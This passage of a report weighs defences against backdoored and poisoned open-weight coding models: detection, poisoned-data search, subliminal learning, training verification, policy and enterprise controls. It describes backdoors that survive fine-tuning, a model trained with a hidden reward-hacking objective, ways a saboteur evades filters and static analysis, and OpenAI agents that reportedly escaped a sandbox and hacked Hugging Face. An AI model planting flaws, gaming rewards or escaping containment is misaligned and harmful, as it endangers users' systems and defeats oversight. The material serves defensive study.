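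Whether defence is possible can depend on what the attacker controls. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a paper from the same year by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, in which the attacker chooses the task and the input that the defender must classify is random. Christiano and colleagues found that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others. In Goldwasser and colleagues' own setup, the attacker chooses the input but not the task, which seems closer to the situation of a saboteur with a particular target.

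None of this yet works for code. Addition has a rule that links the answer to one question with the answers to other, random questions, but nobody knows a comparable rule for writing secure programs. A coding model might not meet the accuracy condition either, since even unsabotaged models wrote vulnerable code more than 10% of the time in some tests. A company could borrow the general idea by replacing its name with a random one in every request. This should stop a backdoor triggered only by the company's name, but not one triggered by the kind of software it makes, and it comes with no guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence and leave open whether suitable patterns are common in real data.

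### Removal by noise or further training

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested another defence that doesn't require detection. The defender adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's outputs, so a small, precise change to the input has little effect. This works if the defender knows roughly how much a trigger alters the input. A saboteur who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change, and adding enough noise to block it might make the model useless. The method also works better on numerical inputs than on text, because changing a few characters of a programming request can change its meaning.

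Most companies would probably try fine-tuning first. Choudhary and colleagues found that it reduced their attack's success inconsistently, depending on the network and the images, and concluded that it was unreliable on its own. They tested image classifiers, but their results agree with the "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which a coding backdoor survived safety training.

Fine-tuning is also not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a neural network into another of similar size that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard method of training. A backdoor in the converted network would survive any amount of fine-tuning by that method. However, the owner would soon notice that fine-tuning had no effect, and would have good reason to stop using the model. A saboteur would do better with a backdoor that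 survives while the rest of the model learns normally. Goldwasser and colleagues left open how far their white-box backdoors could be made to do this.

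## Would access to the training data settle the question?

The security argument in *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1* depends on auditors finding sabotage in the training data that they would miss in the weights. Some evidence suggests they would find it, but the most direct experiment involved one model and four teams.

### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these quirks. The finished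 model also exploited some that had appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned to give whatever answers it expected reward models to score highly.

The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, failed. Between them, the successful teams searched the training data, probed the model with unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that a person can try to interpret.

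This is weak evidence for the value of data. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. Even with six teams, three of them with access, if three teams succeeded, they would be the three with access 5% of the time by chance. The game is also hard to repeat because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, human auditors are in short supply and can't play again once they know the answer.

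For an open-weight model, the useful comparison is between having only the weights and having both the weights and the data, but no team in the game had only the weights. The game's data was also unusually revealing because it included documents that plainly described the quirks. A saboteur's data might contain only flawed programs that mention a bank, with no explanation of why they were included.

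### Searching for poisoned examples

An auditor who reads documents at random is unlikely to find a small amount of poison. Suppose a dataset of 10 billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough in the pretraining experiments described earlier. A random sample of 1 million documents has about a 2.5% chance of including a poisoned one. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to sample about 119 million documents, and would then have to recognise the poisoned document.

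A program can search all the training data instead. According to Casper and colleagues, the filter O'Brien and colleagues used to remove biology text needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. It also discarded many harmless documents. A developer cleaning a dataset can accept such errors, but they are a serious problem for an auditor who wants to accuse someone. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that compares word frequencies with those in ordinary data. The filter caught every example containing a conspicuous made-up trigger word, but it also flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset. At that rate, it would flag 360 million of 10 billion clean documents.

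The search is much easier if the auditor can guess the target. Suppose 2,000 code files mention a particular bank, including all 250 poisoned ones, and 10% of the other 1,750 contain a vulnerability. The poisoned files would raise the share of vulnerable files from 10% to about 21%, which static analysis could easily reveal. A clue from the model's behaviour would help too. If a coding model kept inserting the same secret value into encryption software, anyone with the data could search for that value and might find its source in seconds.

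### Tracing an answer to its sources

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this kind of search automatically for Ai2's fully open models. The tool looks for passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. The training data for the largest model it supported consisted of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

Scanning that much text for every answer would be far too slow, so the tool uses an index built in advance. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match for a passage, the tool looks up where the passage would belong in this list. The entries on either side share the most opening tokens with the passage, so one lookup is enough. The tool runs these lookups from every starting point in the answer at once.

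It then keeps the matches with the least common words, because a match for "on the other hand" would be useless. Answers in one test averaged 458 tokens, and for an answer of that length it keeps 23 passages and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The whole process took about 4.5 seconds. Another language model rated the top document's relevance at 1.82 out of 3 on average, so even the best match was often only loosely related to the answer.

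Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. This matters for vulnerable code, since an unsafe database query would probably match hundreds of innocent tutorials. Methods exist for estimating which examples influenced an answer, but they need too much computing power to run on trillions of tokens.

Code is also harder to trace than prose. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind another method on snippets of more than 15. Programmers and models often rename variables, which breaks the match. If the poisoned example calls a value `name` and the model calls it `customer`, OLMoTrace finds only short fragments that many documents share.

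### Checking exclusions and retraining

Training data would help most in checking whether a developer left out examples of secure programming, which is very hard to determine from the weights. An auditor could count the safe and unsafe database queries in the data and compare the ratio with that in public code. However, the finished dataset doesn't show what the developer discarded, so the auditor would also need the original collection and the filtering code to run the filter and examine what it removes. This wouldn't prove intent, but the auditor could see the filtering rule and ask who wrote it.

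With the data and the training code, an auditor could also delete suspicious examples and retrain the model, which would produce the clean reference model that auditors of an original release usually lack. If the new model stopped writing unsafe queries for the bank, the deleted examples would be the likely cause. If it kept writing them, the result would be hard to interpret, because the auditor might have deleted the wrong examples. Retraining costs much less when the suspicion concerns fine-tuning than when it concerns pretraining.

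### Harmless-looking data can carry a trait

All these methods assume that a person or a program can recognise poisoned examples. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that this is not always true. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student was then much more likely to choose the owl.

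In their experiments, this worked when the teacher and student started from the same base model, or from closely matched ones, and generally failed otherwise. A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why the starting point matters. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the grid of numbers that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs. The teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by Jd. A student that starts from the same weights and takes one small step towards those outputs changes its own weights by an amount proportional to JᵀJd. The dot product of the two changes is

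d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

This is a squared length, so it can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves at least slightly towards it, whether the outputs are about owls or numbers. If the student has a different base model, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

Later experiments suggest that a shared base model makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed in their initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted how often a student's preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every comparable student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

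| Teacher and student | Runs that exceeded every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the 0.8-point increase in the last row is well above what chance would produce, but it would be of little use to a saboteur.

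The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of an adapter. Tang and colleagues did observe it with full fine-tuning, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning can transmit a preference but needs the most data, in one case a million examples. The effect in Nief and colleagues' tests also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% with blank instructions. This dependence is a drawback for a saboteur who wants the trait to appear everywhere, but it could also hide the trait from an auditor who tests the model with different instructions.

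An auditor might still detect the signal in the dataset as a whole. Tang and colleagues made new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies as the teacher's. In the Pythia models, these sequences transmitted 40% to 92% of the original effect, so much of the signal came from some numbers being more common than usual. In another family of models, they transmitted only 5% to 36%. An auditor could look for unusual frequencies, but would need to know what frequencies to expect from an uncompromised teacher.

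Draganov and colleagues obtained a stronger result with ordinary text. They made datasets of short replies to everyday requests, such as "A software intermediary" in reply to a request to explain an API. Training on these replies gave models a favourable attitude to a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and the attitude passed between different families of models. No filter in the main tests flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones, even though one filter was a language model with a full description of the attack. Questioning the finished models worked better. A judge flagged every poisoned model as having something wrong with it, but it also flagged the clean model 30% of the time, and it did substantially worse when the attitude appeared only after a trigger.

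Neither kind of experiment planted vulnerable code. Draganov and colleagues say they did not test the quality of a model's code, and an attitude toward a country is simpler than a rule to write one particular flaw for one customer. Most of their datasets were entirely poisoned, and the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. An outsider who plants a few web pages could hardly reach such shares, but a developer could fill a whole stage of fine-tuning with text from a sabotaged model and then publish all of it.

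### Proving which data produced the weights

An auditor also needs to know that the data it receives is what the model was trained on. A dishonest developer could delete the poisoned examples before handing the data over, or train the model on a secret dataset first. An auditor could catch this by repeating the whole training run and comparing the results. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, reject this as a routine check because a government would need as much computing power as all the developers it audited. They propose checking parts of the run instead.

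Before training, the developer computes a hash H of every document, which changes completely if anyone alters the document. The developer then combines these into one number:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the documents and r is a small random number that lets the developer run several experiments. A public procedure uses s to generate the model's initial weights and the order of the data. If the developer later removes even one document, s changes, which changes the initial weights and the order. This makes it very hard to invent a different dataset that would have led to the same model. It should also block the backdoor described earlier that relies on tampering with the initial random numbers, because the developer can no longer choose them freely.

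During training, the developer saves checkpoints. The auditor can take one checkpoint, train on the documents that supposedly came next, and see whether the result is close to the following checkpoint. It won't match exactly, because doing the same calculations in a different order changes the rounding slightly.

Choi and colleagues also found a test that needs less computing power. A model tends to predict documents unusually well just after training on them, and the advantage then fades. The auditor can therefore check whether each checkpoint does best on the documents it was supposedly trained on most recently. If the auditor used 1% of the data, the test would take about 1.3% of the computing power used for training. It detected invented checkpoints and missing data in experiments with GPT-2, and the underlying pattern also appeared in Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters.

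The low-compute test can't detect secretly added data, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test. When the researchers added 5% of unrelated data to one of 18 segments of a training run, the test did not detect it. But the weights had changed by a suspicious amount in that segment, and retraining it revealed the addition.

A backdoor might need far less data than that, and Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect one. Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the auditor retrains ten at random. The auditor has a 1% chance of choosing an affected segment if the saboteur puts all 250 poisoned documents in one segment, and a 94% chance if each document is in a different segment. But a single document among millions would probably change the weights by less than the usual rounding differences. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training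 data doesn't exist until the model produces it.

*PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) checks single training steps, so there is less honest data to mask a poisoned example. After each step, the auditor repeats the calculation for only the last few layers of the model and compares the new weights with the developer's. This check can be up to three times faster than the training step. For most of the models tested, it detected undisclosed poisoned data that made up 10% of a batch. For one model, the poisoned share had to reach 50% to be detected, unless the auditor checked more layers.

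Seddik and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, on models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A pretraining batch can contain thousands of documents, so one poisoned document would make up a share of the batch at least 100 times smaller than the smallest share they tested. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the developer, and the method is poorly suited to adapters. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) addresses the rounding differences more directly, but its trusted auditor has to replay the training. In the paper's example, replaying 11 seconds of training took 13.5 seconds.

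### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that someone did a calculation correctly, and anybody can check it without seeing the private numbers involved. In principle, a developer could keep the training data secret, publish hashes of it, and prove that training on it produced the published weights.

Generating these proofs still takes far too long for pretraining a large model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image classifier with about 10 million parameters. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run had 18,000 steps. Proving that many steps at Kaizen's speed would take about six months, even for the image classifier, which is less than a tenth the size of GPT-2. Proving time depends heavily on the network's design. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step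 for an eight-layer network with the same number of parameters.

Fine-tuning an adapter is easier to prove because most of the weights stay fixed. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs for adapters on models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which ties its proofs to a declared dataset, reports an average proving time of 16.8 seconds per step for a small adapter. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take about two days to prove, and a laptop could check the final proof in a fifth of a second. This could be practical for a company that republishes other people's models and wants to show what it changed.

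Liang and colleagues' own method also reaches 13 billion parameters, at about 131 seconds per proof, but it proves how well a model scored on a test, not how it was trained. The developer commits to a set of weights, the auditor chooses some test text, and the developer proves the model's score on that text. This could be useful for a closed model, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run the same test themselves.

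| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, segment checks | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute, plus any retraining | That nobody added a few documents |
| Seddik and colleagues, step checks | 1.5 billion | At best, a third of the training time for each step checked | That the declared data is harmless |
| Kaizen, in Liang and colleagues | 10 million | 882 seconds per step | That the declared data is harmless |
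| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Adapter only | 16.8 seconds per step | That the declared data or the original model is harmless |
| Liang and colleagues, proof of a test score | 13 billion | 131 seconds per proof | Anything about the training data |

Even a perfect proof of training would not show that the data is harmless. A saboteur could declare every poisoned document and still pass, hoping that nobody would notice 250 documents among 10 billion. The proof would still be useful if somebody noticed them later, because the developer couldn't deny having trained on them.

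### Who should see the data?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including models under open-source licences, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, calls for the names of large public datasets and of the top 10% of internet domains the developer collected from, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Developers need only describe in general terms any licensed data, users' data and text generated by other models.

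The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and it would do little to expose sabotage. The developer might not have to list the domains of obscure websites that hosted a few hundred poisoned pages. A dishonest developer could describe a whole poisoned dataset with an accurate but uninformative phrase such as "synthetic programming exercises". The summary might help investigators who had already found a poisoned website, since they could see which developers listed it.

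Publishing the full data lets far more people search it, including people who learn of a suspicious phrase years later. It could also expose private information and copyrighted work, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge their tracing tool could make easier to find. A developer could publish everything except the sensitive documents, but a saboteur could then hide the poison among the withheld documents. Publication might also help outsiders poison the next model by showing them which websites the developer uses.

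Developers have commercial objections too. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to manage training data, predicts that companies will hesitate to reveal training records that include a model's weights. Developers of open-weight models have already published their weights, so their objection is narrower. But their choice of data and their checkpoints could still help a competitor build a similar model.

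Confidential inspection would avoid many of the problems with publishing the training data. Choi and colleagues suggest using an isolated computing cluster that both the developer and the auditor trust. The developer would give the auditor only hashes of the data and weights, and would load the real files onto the cluster for the checks. If the developer also published the hashes, later investigators could confirm that they have the same data. Copyrighted books and patient records would not become public, though the law might still restrict who could inspect them.

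However, the public would have to trust the inspectors, and a small team might miss what thousands of outside researchers would find. Agreeing on a team could also be difficult, because a Chinese developer might refuse to show its data to American inspectors, and American customers might not believe a report from Chinese inspectors.

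## What can users and governments do without a reliable test?

A company that wants to use an open-weight model today cannot wait for governments to agree on inspectors. Suppose a payments company wants to use a downloaded model as a coding agent to edit its production code, the software its customers use. Several large firms already do something similar. The online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from American closed models to Chinese open-weight ones, and its coding costs fell by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase also run production work on Chinese open-weight models, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*.

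Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, announced a joint paper by Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA for such companies. The paper advises them to "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security. For the payments company, this means confirming where its file came from before testing what the model does.

### Checking the signature

To sign a model, a developer calculates a hash of every file in the release and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the hashes and check the signature against the developer's public certificate. If somebody has changed even one weight, the check fails. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its catalogue.

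This would stop the payments company from installing altered copies of a signed model, such as those AISLE and ProjectDiscovery made, as long as it checks against the right certificate. But a stranger can sign a sabotaged model with their own key. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, treats signing as a basis for trust between model makers and users. That works only if the company has already decided whose signatures to accept.

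A valid signature, like a matching hash, doesn't show that the original is safe. If someone sabotaged the model before its release, the developer would sign the sabotaged file and every later check would pass. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". Knowing exactly which file you have also doesn't tell you how the model behaves.

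If a model has no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record its integrity as an unresolved risk. When an uploader doesn't name the original model, a free tool from the network company Cisco may help identify it. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) explains that the tool compares two models' architectures before loading any weights. It can also compare features of the weights to check whether the models share an origin. It can't determine whether the differences between them are harmful.

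The company also has to check for ordinary malicious software. Developers have often distributed models in a format called Pickle, which can run a hidden program when someone opens the file. Researchers at the security company F5 warn against relying on scans by the website hosting a model to guarantee safety. A simpler precaution is to accept only formats that store numbers and cannot contain a program.

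### Reviewing the code

The company can treat every change the agent proposes as untrusted, run static analysis on it and have a programmer read it before it goes into production. These checks work the same way whether a flaw is deliberate or accidental, and the company would need them anyway, because unsabotaged models often write vulnerable code. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, also recommends human review and technical validation, because companies that run open-weight models themselves may have no supplier that has agreed to cover their losses if the output causes harm.

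Static analysis and human review are more likely to catch an unsafe database query than a missing login check. A saboteur can also run popular static analysis tools while preparing the model and train it only on flaws those tools miss.

Even fairly good checks give limited protection against an attacker who needs only one way in. Suppose a company's static analysis catches half of the vulnerabilities a model plants, and its programmers catch half of the rest. Each vulnerability then has a 25% chance of reaching production. If the model plants ten, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The seven or eight that the company caught would probably look like ordinary mistakes, so it might not suspect the model.

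Good records can limit the damage later. If the company logs which version of which model wrote each change, it can find the affected code when somebody discovers a backdoor. It should also record the model's ancestry. Otherwise, according to Help Net Security's article on the Cisco tool, investigators can't tell whether a problem began in the model, its parent or a later round of fine-tuning.

### Restricting the agent

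Restricting access could have stopped ProjectDiscovery's backdoored agent from handing over a project's credentials, whereas code review would not have. The payments company can run its agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet connection and no passwords for live systems. The agent can then propose changes, but only a person can put them into production. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face quoted in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including its permissions and sandbox.

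Open-weight models are easier to isolate because a company can run them on its own machines without any outside connection. Complete isolation is inconvenient, though, because programming tools often need to download other software, so the company may have to allow connections to a few approved addresses. An agent that found a password could also leak it by writing it into a file that the company later publishes.

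Sandboxes sometimes fail. The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment. They were running with lowered safety requirements, according to SAN, and were probably much better at attacking computers than typical coding agents.

A more basic limitation is that the agent's code is supposed to leave the sandbox. Once the payments company installs a vulnerable program, that program has access to live data and passwords, no matter how tightly the company confined the agent that wrote it.

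In their paper, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend layered controls that a company can update quickly, including filters on inputs and outputs, access limits and human oversight. They argue that developers may take too long to retrain and redistribute a model when a new threat appears. In December 2026 NVIDIA followed the paper with Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and training tools developed with Microsoft and others. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, a public safety index now uses the two companies' list of risks and tests models with both harmful and legitimate requests. The index is useful for comparing safeguards, but its tests would miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in any of the requests.

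### Adding a second model as reviewer

The company can also have a second, independently trained model review the first one's code. In the example above, a reviewer that caught 80% of the remaining vulnerabilities would cut each one's chance of reaching production from 25% to 5%. The chance that at least one of ten gets through would fall from 94% to about 40%. These figures are probably optimistic, because the flaws that static analysis and programmers miss are likely to be harder than average for the second model to catch too.

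Language models vary a lot in how well they review code. The model that scored CrowdStrike's tests did well in a small check, but the model used in gersonkroiz's attempt to repeat those tests flagged most ordinary answers as vulnerable. Programmers would soon start to ignore alarms from a reviewer that raised so many.

Independent models are also hard to choose, because models from different companies can share weights. Cisco studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Some are built on weights from Alibaba's Qwen, and others on weights from Meta's Llama or from NVIDIA itself. If a company wrote code with Qwen and reviewed it with a Qwen-based Nemotron, a backdoor in the shared weights could affect both models, even though the company might think it was using one Chinese model and one American one.

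Two models with no weights in common may still share a trigger if they trained on the same poisoned web pages or if one trained on the other's answers. The company can make the reviewer less likely to see a shared trigger by showing it only the code, with the original request and the customer's name removed. This won't help if the trigger is in the code itself.

### Would a closed model be safer?

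The payments company could instead pay for a closed model, which runs on its supplier's machines. But that supplier could have planted a backdoor too, and the company would have less chance of finding it with only black-box access.

| | Open-weight model on the company's machines | Closed model from a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the weights? | Anyone | The supplier |
| Who can see the training data? | Usually only the developer | Usually only the supplier |
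| Who decides when the model changes? | The company | Usually the supplier |
| Does the company's code leave its machines? | Not necessarily | Usually |
| Who watches for misuse across all users? | Nobody | The supplier |
| Who pays if the model causes harm? | Often the company | Depends on the contract |

Central monitoring is an advantage of closed models. Anthropic found people using its closed model, Claude, in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and CBS News reports that the company banned and reported the accounts. This shows that a supplier can catch misuse by its customers, but not that it would notice sabotage of its own model or admit to it. Still, a supplier that did find a fault could correct it for everybody at once, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do.

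Customers can sue a supplier and politicians can question it, but they may not get the evidence they want. In September 2026, the office of US congressman Casar published a letter complaining that Anthropic had not released the logs he had requested about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

A downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* presents this as a benefit for businesses that have tested a model on their own work. Outsiders can also repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same weights, as they tried to do with DeepSeek-R1. No one else can switch off a user's downloaded copy. By contrast, a US export-control order in June 2026 took two closed commercial models offline for all users for 18 days, according to siliconsandstudio.

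Developers of closed models have the same opportunity to sabotage them as developers of open-weight models. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, says open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", which may be true of misuse. Backdoors can stay hidden even when everyone has the weights. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, replies to Princen in the Cybernews article that everyone can see flaws in open models, which allows people to fix them, but this is too optimistic about backdoors.

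For the payments company, who trained the model probably matters more than whether the weights are public. A well-known developer it could sue is a safer choice than an anonymous uploader. If such a developer published its weights and also sold a support contract, the company could get many of the advantages of both open and closed models.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026 Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese open-weight model, set off an argument in the US about whether to restrict such models. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese labs it accused of stealing American research through distillation (training one model on another's outputs), according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

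On 24 July, a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The letter had 77 signatories within days, according to ComplexDiscovery, and more than 270 by 3 August. OpenAI signed it, although on 22 July Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

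The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that open models strengthen competition, give customers more control, and provide defenders with tools as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face's experience supports the last point. The company used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after American closed models refused to analyse the malicious code.

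The signatories also argue that outsiders can examine open models and find their weaknesses, while closed ones can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They compare this to open-source software, where transparency can improve security. The comparison is weaker for sabotage, since programmers can't read weights the way they read source code. The letter doesn't ask developers to publish their training data.

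Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He prefers controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears, for example, that an attacker could make a dangerous virus much faster than anyone could organise a defence.

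Both sides have commercial interests. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, while Anthropic competes with those models. The Next Web notes that the White House has also accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models to build Kimi K3.

Banning American businesses from using open-weight models could protect them from sabotaged ones, although it would also deprive them of many harmless ones. Amodei argues that such a ban would not prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. That is a good argument about misuse, but it doesn't apply to sabotage, where legitimate businesses are the likely victims. Mandatory testing might still miss a triggered backdoor.

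### Bans on Chinese models and other rules

An article in Tech Policy Press goes further than Anthropic, arguing that the US should outlaw open-weight models that fail official safety assessments. Most users get these models through Hugging Face or large cloud companies, which American law can reach, so a ban would deter ordinary companies from using them. The article acknowledges that a ban would not reach facilities and users abroad, and calls for cooperation with China. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, doubts that American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading.

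The US National Defense Authorization Act for the 2026 fiscal year bans DeepSeek models from the intelligence agencies' systems, according to Splunk's *Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility*. The General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for the whole government, has proposed a much broader clause that would require contractors to supply only AI developed in the US, with no foreign components. The clause was still a draft in March 2026.

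An intelligence agency doesn't need proof of sabotage to avoid a supplier that a rival government could put under pressure. But country of origin is a crude test. The draft clause might exclude an American company's Nemotron model because it contains Qwen weights. It would not exclude a model that an American developer had unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages.

Other government measures address different parts of the problem. South Korea temporarily removed DeepSeek's app from its national app stores over claims that the company sent users' data to China. People who run the weights offline don't face that risk. China's main rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public there, whether or not the weights are open, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. The EU's AI Act requires the summary of training content described earlier.

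None of these measures requires a company to search a model's weights for backdoors. Article 15 of the AI Act comes closer by requiring high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent and detect the poisoning of training data and pretrained components. These duties do not apply yet, and a coding assistant inside a payments company would probably not count as high-risk. The article doesn't name a test that models must pass, and no existing scanner is reliable enough to serve as one.
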